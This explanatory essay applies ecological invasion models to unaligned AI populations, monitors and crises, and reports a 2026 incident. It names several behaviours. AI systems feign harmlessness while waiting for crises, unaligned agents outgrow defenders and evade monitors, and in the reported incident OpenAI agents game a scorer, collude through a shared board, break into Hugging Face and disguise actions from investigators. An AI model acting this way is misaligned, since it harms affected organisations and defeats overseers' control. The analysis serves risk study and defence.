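People might also refuse help from aligned AIs. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good artificial general intelligences would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because attack can be easier than defence and partly because people would not trust the good ones enough. A crisis involving misbehaving AI could deepen that distrust, and worried officials might switch off aligned defenders along with other AI systems. Christiano's warning about automated monitors also applies, since defenders trained in a similar way may have the same faults as the systems they watch.

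Crises can tighten oversight as well as weaken it. After an attack, owners may disconnect machines, banks may freeze accounts and governments may take control of data centres. Christiano thought that people might not respond to the danger until they had a clear warning, and that a society that stopped every small failure might never get a medium-sized one. A limited crisis could therefore leave the world harder to invade. But rules introduced a month after the upheaval come too late to keep out a system that gained a foothold in the first week.

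### Waiting for an opening

A buried seed can lie dormant for years, but a capable AI system might also watch for a crisis such as a war, prepare for it and appear harmless in the meantime. If openings exist 5% of the time, a newcomer that arrives at random has a 5% chance of finding one. A system that can wait safely will find one eventually, so the rarity of openings would protect much less against AI than against weeds such as thistles.

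Waiting for a crisis also poses difficulties for an unaligned AI. Suppose that each year brings a 10% chance of a serious crisis. A model that its developer will replace in six months has about a 5% chance of encountering one, while a copy that can hide for ten years has a 65% chance. But a copy that can hide for that long already has somewhere to run where nobody can switch it off, which is the foothold the crisis was supposed to provide. Developers also keep releasing newer systems. If those are aligned and people use them for defence, an old copy may be unable to exploit a crisis that it could have exploited earlier.

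## Mathematical models of unaligned AI populations

An unaligned AI system that gains a foothold in a crisis may still disappear afterwards, as a thistle may once the grass has grown back. The outcome depends on whether the system spreads faster than defenders remove it. Ecologists have long used equations to study such balances, and in 2026 several researchers applied similar ones to AI. For example, Geist, Meyer and colleagues derived three risk indicators from population and ecosystem models in *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026). Nobody has yet observed an unaligned AI population growing out of control, so these models only show what follows from their assumptions.

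### A population threshold

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, asked when a population of unaligned AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would keep growing. They count an agent as a member only if it is running and can help to add further members, so a copied file that nobody runs does not count. In their model, the members make one joint attempt to add more in each interval of time:

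expected change in N per interval = N × (κ × p − μ)

Here N is the number of members, p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new members per existing member after a success, and μ is the fraction of members lost, for example to shutdown. The population grows if p is greater than μ/κ, the break-even chance. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.20, the break-even chance is 20%.

If each member of a population acted alone, its chance of success would not depend on how many others there were. A hundred members would gain and lose a hundred times as many as one member, so the population's size would not affect whether it grew or shrank. Collaboration changes this because a larger group has a better chance of success. Ecologists call a benefit of numbers an Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A strong Allee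 effect creates a critical size, below which a population shrinks and above which it grows.

To estimate how much numbers help, Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through branching choices. Searching one step deeper resolves a fixed fraction of the remaining failures but multiplies the work. If N members do N times as much useful work as one, the chance of success is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N / N₀)^(−β)

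where p₀ is the chance measured in a test group of N₀ members, and β is the collaboration gain. In their illustration, 16 agents have a 10% chance of success and β is 0.035. Doubling the group then removes only about 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure, but almost five doublings are enough to reach the break-even chance of 20%:

critical population = 16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would see the population shrink, although a population of 500 would grow. Each agent's chance of success therefore depends on how many arrive together, whereas the earlier formula for thistle seeds gave each seed an independent chance. Five hundred agents may succeed if they arrive together but all fail if they arrive one at a time.

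### A temporary shock

Crawley and Tanaka hold the agents' surroundings constant, so their paper does not cover a crisis. The calculations below, which are not theirs, apply their formula to an invented crisis. Suppose a war draws away security staff and the fraction of agents lost per interval falls from 0.20 to 0.15, while κ stays at 1. The break-even chance falls to 15% and the critical population to about 82. When the staff return, the critical population goes back to 463, and a population still below that size starts to shrink.

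| Members when the shock begins | Initial growth per interval | Intervals needed to reach 463 | Members after a 20-interval shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.5% | Never | 33 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 74 | 117 |
| 200 | 2.6% | 23 | 405 |
| 300 | 3.8% | 10 | 827 |

A population of 100 is above the temporary threshold, but so close that it hardly grows. Only the population of 300 outlasts a shock of 20 intervals. A short shock of this size therefore helps only populations that were already fairly near the normal threshold. The length of an interval isn't specified in the formula, so 74 intervals could be about ten weeks if each is a day, or about six years if each is a month.

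A population of 100 reaches 463 sooner if defences break down further. It takes about 20 intervals if losses fall to 0.10, and still takes about nine if defenders remove none of the AIs.

A crash that leaves compute idle might instead raise κ, because each success would give access to more machines. If κ rises from 1 to 1.33 and losses stay at 0.20, the break-even chance is again 15% and the critical population 82. But the population of 100 now reaches 463 in about 55 intervals instead of 74, because each success adds more members.

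Crises can also destroy unaligned systems, and a population that needs a minimum size to grow could lose a secure foothold this way. If a power failure switches off half of a population of 600, the remaining 300 are below the normal threshold and will shrink unless defences have weakened too.

### Chance, scarcity and the gain from numbers

The threshold of 463 is based on average growth, which can be misleading here for the same reason as in the example of good and bad years. In the model, one joint attempt succeeds or fails for the whole population. With κ at 1 and losses at 0.20, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. At a 20% chance of success, the average multiplier is exactly 1, but a typical population shrinks by about 6% per interval because long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. A typical population would need a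 success chance of about 27.5% to hold steady, which requires about 7,800 members by the same formula.

The gap between 463 and 7,800 narrows if each interval brings smaller gains and losses. A population below 463 can also pass it by luck, since a single success would take 300 members to 540 even in calm times. So 463 is not a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous population sizes.

Crawley and Tanaka also assume that resources do not run short, which leaves out the main variable in the theory of fluctuating resources. They note that κ would otherwise depend on population size. As an invented example, κ could fall linearly from 1 when the population is tiny to 0 when it fills all the poorly guarded machines.

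| Room on poorly guarded machines | Populations that grow at normal loss rates |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | Above 463 |
| 20,000 members | Between about 570 and 4,800 |
| 10,000 members | None |

With room for 10,000, no population of any size can grow. A crisis that doubled the room would create a chance to grow, much as Davis and colleagues proposed for plants. A group of fewer than about 570 still could not grow.

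A larger population may also be easier to notice, in which case the loss rate would rise with size. Crawley and Tanaka mention this possibility but keep the loss rate constant. They do test other assumptions about how much useful work a group does.

| Useful work as the group grows | Result, with the other values unchanged |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to numbers | Populations above 463 grow |
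| Rises more slowly (as N to the power 0.72) | Populations above about 1,714 grow |
| Levels off because of a bottleneck | Populations above about 550 grow |
| Falls again in very large groups | Only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow |

With the bottleneck, no population grows if the collaboration gain is below about 0.026, which is not far from the 0.035 in their example.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that many agents working in parallel would dramatically increase capability. A threshold can exist without a dramatic increase, but the critical population depends strongly on the size of the gain. If β were 0.01 instead of 0.035, the critical population would be about two million.

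Data on this gain are scarce. Crawley and Tanaka found published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks, neither of which tests whether agents can add members to a population. On the software security benchmark, the fitted gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much the agents reasoned. In the example, those two values give critical populations of about 1,780 and 88. Each fit uses only three points, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending the curves to larger groups.

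### Competition with aligned systems

The agents in this model face defenders but no competitors. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) adds competition by assuming that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share of its resources to people. An unaligned one keeps everything unless monitors catch it and take some away. Unaligned variants can invade if their expected loss to monitors is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up.

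If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, fewer of them do their job as unaligned variants spread. This creates a tipping point:

tipping share = 1 − (share left to people ÷ expected penalty when all monitors are aligned)

In the invented cases below, aligned variants leave 10% of their resources to people, and monitors take half the resources of any unaligned variant they catch.

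| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | What happens to unaligned variants |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | They die out if they start below 50% of the population |
| 25% | 12.5% | They die out if they start below 20% |
| 15% | 7.5% | They spread from any starting share |

If a crisis cuts the chance of detection from 40% to 15%, the tipping point disappears and even a very rare unaligned variant begins to spread. When detection recovers, the tipping point returns at 50%, and a variant that starts at 5% of the population needs about 70 rounds of growth to get there. As in the shock calculation, a shorter crisis lets the newcomer grow without making its success permanent. But in that calculation a population of 50 shrank even while defences were weak, whereas here even a very rare variant grows. Whether a crisis helps a rare variant therefore depends largely on whether unaligned systems need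 to work together to spread.

A crisis might favour aligned systems if people choose which systems to repair. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) present a model in which the AI systems in a family share software or hardware, so they can all fail at once. Each system can use some of its resources to help people or use everything for its own replication. Helping slows a family's growth in normal times, but people may restore helpful systems first after a failure.

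In the simplest case, people never restore the wrong system and no system can restore itself. Natural selection then favours families in which the share of helpful behaviour equals the chance of a shock divided by the fraction of normal growth lost by helping. If each training cycle has a 2% chance of a shock and helping reduces growth by 10%, the favoured share is 20%. At a 5% chance per cycle, it rises to 50%. More frequent shocks therefore favour more helpful behaviour, which is the reverse of the disturbance hypothesis. Restoring the right systems after a shock resembles sowing native grasses on burned ground before cheatgrass takes over.

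The benefit disappears easily. With the 2% and 10% figures, selection favours no helpful behaviour if people direct their help with less than about 86% accuracy, or if the systems' own capacity for restoration reaches about a fifth of what people provide. Growth in the AI population has a similar effect because it spreads limited human help more thinly. A crisis confusing enough to let in an unaligned system might also stop people from telling which systems deserve repair.

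### Cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

A 2026 model from the research group EleutherAI, written mainly by David Johnston, concerns unaligned behaviour that arises inside AI development. Such behaviour resembles a hidden fault in the resident population more than a species that arrives later. The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI systems into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct the next generation, while uncooperative labour makes this harder. Each pool tends to reproduce itself.

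Three rates largely determine the outcome:

- Leakage is the fraction of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems. The central estimate is about 6%.
- Self-propagation is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. EleutherAI sets the two equal, partly on the strength of the strategy-stealing assumption.
- Detection and repair remove uncooperative behaviour. At the start, monitors find half of it, and developers have repaired about 28% of the total.

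The uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles near 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats, somewhat arbitrarily, as the start of high risk. A calculation from the published equations shows why it stays there. Of every 100 units of AI labour, 75 are cooperative but leak about 4.7 units of uncooperative labour. The 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, which brings the uncooperative total to about 29.7. By this stage uncooperative labour has become better at evading monitors, so repairs catch only about 19% of that total, or 5.6 units, leaving about 24. Some of the caught work is lost altogether, so total output falls to about 96 units and the uncooperative share remains about 25%.

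EleutherAI also worked out which single changes would keep the share below 10%.

| What changes | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage | About half the central estimate |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative labour | About 30% less effective than that of cooperative labour |
| Monitoring effort | About three times as much |
| Speed of repair | About six times as fast |

Faster repair has a limit, because developers can repair only what monitors have found. Even extremely fast repair leaves the share at about 8%.

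Most of the inputs are rough guesses. The starting share of 5% comes from dividing an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% by an assumed detection rate of 50%, and the nominal range extends to 67%. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative labour is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring, but has no strong reason to choose a factor of two over a factor of ten.

The model's most important assumption may be that all observed misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems. EleutherAI says this is not true today but expects it to become truer. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5% rather than 25%. The 25% figure is therefore a poor forecast, but the model is still useful for finding which measurements would matter most.

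To allow for this uncertainty, EleutherAI ran the model with many combinations of values. The share stayed below 10% in 35% of these simulated worlds. Observed misbehaviour partly predicted the outcome. Among worlds where it was no higher than today when AI labour caught up with human labour, 60% ended with the share below 10%, compared with 29% of worlds where it was higher. But for every path that ended below 10%, there was one that ended above it and looked almost the same to observers.

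### Volatility in the labour model

The main EleutherAI model keeps leakage and self-propagation constant. An appendix lets them vary over time, as they might if uncooperative systems found a new way to spread and people later blocked it. The table shows the share of simulated worlds that stayed below the 10% line. "Heavy-tailed" means extreme swings were more common.

| Size of the swings | Mostly moderate swings | Heavy-tailed swings |
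|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 29% | 25% |
| 40% | 27% | 20% |

Doubling the size of ordinary swings lowered the figure only from 29% to 27%. Keeping the doubled size and making extreme swings more common lowered it further, to 20%. If this carries over to real crises, a few severe ones would matter more than frequent mild ones.

According to EleutherAI, the added risk arises because an unusually good period adds little lasting safety, whereas an unusually bad one may lead to a permanent loss of control. This is plausible, but the simulations do not really test it. They record whether the uncooperative share goes above 10%, and almost any quantity that fluctuates near a threshold will cross it more often than a steady one. EleutherAI acknowledges that its model handles actual loss of control poorly.

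The main model gives a reason to doubt that a brief crisis would have lasting effects. With the central values, the starting share alone does not affect where the share eventually settles. A crisis that pushed the share from 5% to 15% would therefore do no permanent damage unless it also changed something the model leaves out, such as the ability of uncooperative systems to attack their overseers. In the Crawley and Tanaka model, by contrast, a population that crosses the threshold keeps growing after the crisis.

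Even with constant rates, the uncooperative share ended above 10% in 65% of the simulated worlds. The worst volatility raised this to 80%. On these assumptions, crises add to the danger but are not its main source.

### Population pacing

If a population threshold exists, tests on small groups cannot show that large groups are safe. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose "population pacing", in which developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments and measure how success changes with population size. Developers would also estimate how many agents each success adds and how quickly defenders remove them, then keep deployments below the estimated critical population. Crawley and Tanaka call the accompanying tests for runaway growth "ecological red teaming".

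AI agents already run in far larger groups than published tests cover. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but its published multi-agent results on security-related tasks go up to only 16. One reason for the proposal was the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents coordinated an unauthorised attack.

Each new generation of models would need a new estimate of the critical population. In the example, if a better model raised the success chance of 16 agents from 10% to 12%, the critical population would fall from 463 to about 244. At 15%, it would be about 90.

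Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues for a stricter rule, under which governments would outlaw large swarms of agents. He thinks people can supervise only a small group, perhaps fewer than ten. His limit would be easier to check than an uncertain threshold, and it would not depend on a formula fitted to three points. But it would forbid large groups that do useful work safely, and neither approach restrains someone who ignores it.

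Pacing would also need a margin for crises. In the shock calculation, 300 agents could cross the threshold of 463 within ten intervals of weaker defences, so a developer that estimated this threshold might wrongly consider 300 agents safe. A limit below 82 agents would avoid this for a shock of that size. Even then, if agents from different companies could cooperate, several developers could each stay under the limit while their agents together exceeded it.

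## AI incidents and shocks up to December 2026

There is no public record of an unaligned AI system gaining a lasting foothold during a war or a crash. The closest case is a July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack began without any outside crisis.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to a test of hacking skills. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They noticed one another through software they all shared.

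| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent sets up the main message board |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
| 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and most of those on the board join in |
| 12 | Many agents' runs end at once, and activity falls |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents did not need the attack even to cheat.

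The agents broke in during ordinary times, without a war or a crash, which counts against the idea that AI systems need upheaval to gain unauthorised access. They used shared software that let them communicate and credentials that someone had left exposed, both of which were closer to slack resources than to upheaval. They also gained the use of a computing environment that another company's customer had rented.

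The case is weaker evidence on whether a lasting foothold requires an upheaval, because the agents did not clearly gain one. The group grew by recruiting agents that OpenAI had launched, including new batches on 10 and 11 July. When many runs ended early on 12 July, the attack lost all the central coordinators that investigators had identified. The investigators could not establish why the runs ended. A population above the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's model would have replaced such losses itself. This group relied on OpenAI's launches for new members, much as some plant populations rely on repeated sowing.

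The agents were also already running on OpenAI's machines and had permission to install software there, so they were residents with a hidden fault rather than new arrivals.

### Few cases and no comparison group

OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, agreed on the questions with them, and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In at least 96 of these, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions.

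The investigators also acknowledge that, while drafting and editing their report, they considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their conclusions. Even so, companies have reasons to keep incidents private, and the public learns mostly of those that harmed an outsider or that a developer chose to describe. An upheaval could change how many incidents people notice as well as how many occur.

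A fair test would compare incidents per agent-day (one agent running for one day) in calm and turbulent times. Nobody has published such a comparison, and with few incidents it would be inconclusive anyway. Suppose that calm periods produce two serious incidents in 10 million agent-days, and that a crisis covers 500,000 agent-days. At the calm rate, the crisis would produce 0.1 incidents on average. If the crisis made incidents ten times as likely, it would produce one on average, but there would still be a 37% chance of none. Seeing no incidents, or only one, would therefore be weak evidence about whether crises make incidents more likely.

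### Software flaws found faster than people repair them

Software flaws, one of the resources that a newcomer might use, provide far more data. The supply is the flaws that attackers can find, and the uptake is repair. In 2026 the known supply rose abruptly without any disaster, much as a wet spring adds water to a meadow.

By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 security flaws published in 2026, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). By another count, 48,150 were published in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Some of it is also due to the fact that more organisations can now register flaws, according to the scoreboard Zero Day Clock.

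The share of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited stayed near 1.4% during 2026, so the number exploited grew as more flaws were discovered. The share was higher in earlier years, peaking at 2.7% in late 2023, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Exploitation has therefore grown more slowly than discovery since then.

| Comparison | Growth in published flaws | Growth in flaws known to be exploited |
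|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous six months | 45% | 10% |
| Cisco Talos, year to October 2026 | 105% | 37% |
| All of 2025 against 2026 up to mid-November | Over 100% | 54% |

The Talos figures come from Dontje's *There's only so much code* (2026). The bottom row uses VulnCheck's (2026) count of 884 exploited flaws in 2025 and the 1,363 that Cornelißen reports for 2026.

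Garrity concluded at mid-year that AI's effect on exploitation had been real but modest, but the later count is less reassuring. VulnCheck had listed 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, so the total of 1,363 implies 868 more in the next four and a half months. The monthly rate rose from about 80 to about 190, while the share hardly moved. Part of the increase could reflect better detection, because the catalogue records when someone reports exploitation rather than when it began.

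These counts cover attackers of every kind and do not identify any as unaligned AI systems. They show that more openings exist and that attackers are using more of them.

### Reports, repairs and the time between

Many of the flaws published in 2026 had been in old code for years. The danger lies in the time between a flaw's discovery and its repair, after which the software is safer than it was before the discovery. Dontje expects the surge to level off as developers clear this backlog and check new code with AI before releasing it.

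Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how long that interval can be. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026 to give selected organisations a strong model for finding flaws, and it publishes a ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after the software. The ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the two months before November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

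The count of fixes is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 findings that maintainers had patched, whether or not they had replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported, compared with 4% by VulnCheck's measure. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that large partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

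Not every finding is a usable flaw. Of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The raw number of findings therefore overstates the opening, just as a count of bare patches in a meadow would overstate the room for new plants if many of the patches were rock.

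Some of the delay comes from people. Anthropic says human review is what limits how fast it can report findings, and volunteers maintain much of the affected software. This is relevant to the hope that aligned systems would close an opening within minutes, because although AI greatly increased the rate of discovery in 2026, people still had to check the reports, agree on a change and install it.

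Data on patch installation support the same conclusion. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that the median time to install a patch had risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Tenable (2026). That report appeared before most of the year's surge in flaws, so the surge cannot explain the delay. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The median time to install a patch is still shorter than that, but attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws in Garrity's count by the day of publication, too early for a faster response to the announcement to help.

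A patch can help attackers for a while, because anyone who compares the old software with the new can see what was wrong. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly turning known high-risk flaws into attacks, and less to previously unknown flaws. The opening therefore lasts until users install the patch.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's normal wait before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic is making the change because AI can help write repairs and because a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. The second reason fits the ledger, where findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November.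 The shorter deadline will help only if maintainers can keep up, since otherwise flaws will be published before anyone has repaired them.

### Crime during the COVID-19 lockdowns

The surge in flaws tests the effect of extra supply. The COVID-19 pandemic is a better test of the effect of an upheaval, though the attackers were human. It disrupted work and policing almost everywhere but left computers and networks intact.

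*Cybercrime and shifts in opportunities during COVID-19* (Buil-Gil, Miró-Llinares and colleagues, 2021) examined crimes reported to the UK's national fraud centre. Reports rose during the outbreak and were especially high in the two months of strictest lockdown. Online shopping fraud and the hacking of email and social media accounts increased most. Attackers seem to have gained from the crisis.

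The gain also lasted, at least for a while. Buil-Gil, Zeng and Kemp (2021) found that in Northern Ireland, most offline crime fell in the first lockdown and recovered as restrictions eased, while online crime rose and stayed high. However, online crime had been rising before the pandemic, so the pandemic may only have brought forward an increase that was coming anyway. People also kept some of their new online habits, so the supply of victims never fell back to its earlier level.

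The lockdowns moved shopping and work online, which gave attackers more targets, and kept potential offenders at home with time to spare. Crime reports cannot separate these effects from the effect of weaker defences. The rise in hacking and similar crimes also fell mainly on individuals rather than organisations, whereas an AI system looking for large amounts of compute would probably have to get past an organisation's defences.

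It is harder to tell whether newcomers or established criminals gained more. In *Turning Up the Dial*, Vu, Hughes and colleagues (2020) studied two years of transactions on an underground market. Trade increased in every category during the pandemic, which they describe as stimulating the market rather than transforming it. Over the whole period, trade also became more concentrated around influential users. This looks more like established users taking up a surplus than an invasion by newcomers.

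### Borrowed money and idle compute

A financial crash is the shock most likely to leave compute idle without destroying it, though the conditions for a crash are easier to document than idle compute. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area could spread to others. Large cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

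The Bank also put these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure combines existing debt with leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, and is not a loss (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*).

The warning is about debt and share prices, and does not show that chips are unused. A crash might leave less compute idle than the size of the debt suggests, because some of the promised money is for unfinished data centres that have no machines for a newcomer to use. If the machines are already running, a cloud company that loses one customer can lower its price and find another. There is no evidence yet from a crash of how often machines would stay on after both the customers and the security staff had left.

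Thieves already take compute in ordinary times. VulnCheck keeps vulnerable machines online to observe attacks, and Garrity describes intruders who got in through a tool for building AI applications. They collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and installed software that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's machine. Such intruders can use even a busy machine if its owner doesn't notice the extra load. Theft of compute may therefore depend more on owners' attention than on spare capacity, and a crisis could reduce that attention even if every chip stayed busy.

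### How soon newcomers follow

An opening matters only if a capable newcomer arrives before it closes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how long a newcomer takes to arrive, because their developers cannot switch off the copies. Crawley and Tanaka mention that one way a population of agents could grow is by running such models on compromised machines.

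The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The gap was smaller on general benchmarks. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated in December that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public release.

This lag measures when an ability becomes widely available, so it limits how long defenders can expect to have sole access to it. Glasswing began on 7 April, and if the October estimate also applied to the model behind it, comparable open-weight models would be expected in October or November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The lag does not measure when an unaligned system appears, because most open-weight models are not trying to escape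 anyone's control.

In the experiments on native plants, a head start worked because the natives took up light and nutrients before the invader arrived. A head start in finding flaws protects much less if the repairs come after the newcomers arrive. A six-month lag is also long compared with the two days the agents had access to Hugging Face's servers. In a crisis lasting a few weeks, the newcomers best placed to benefit would be systems already in circulation when it began.
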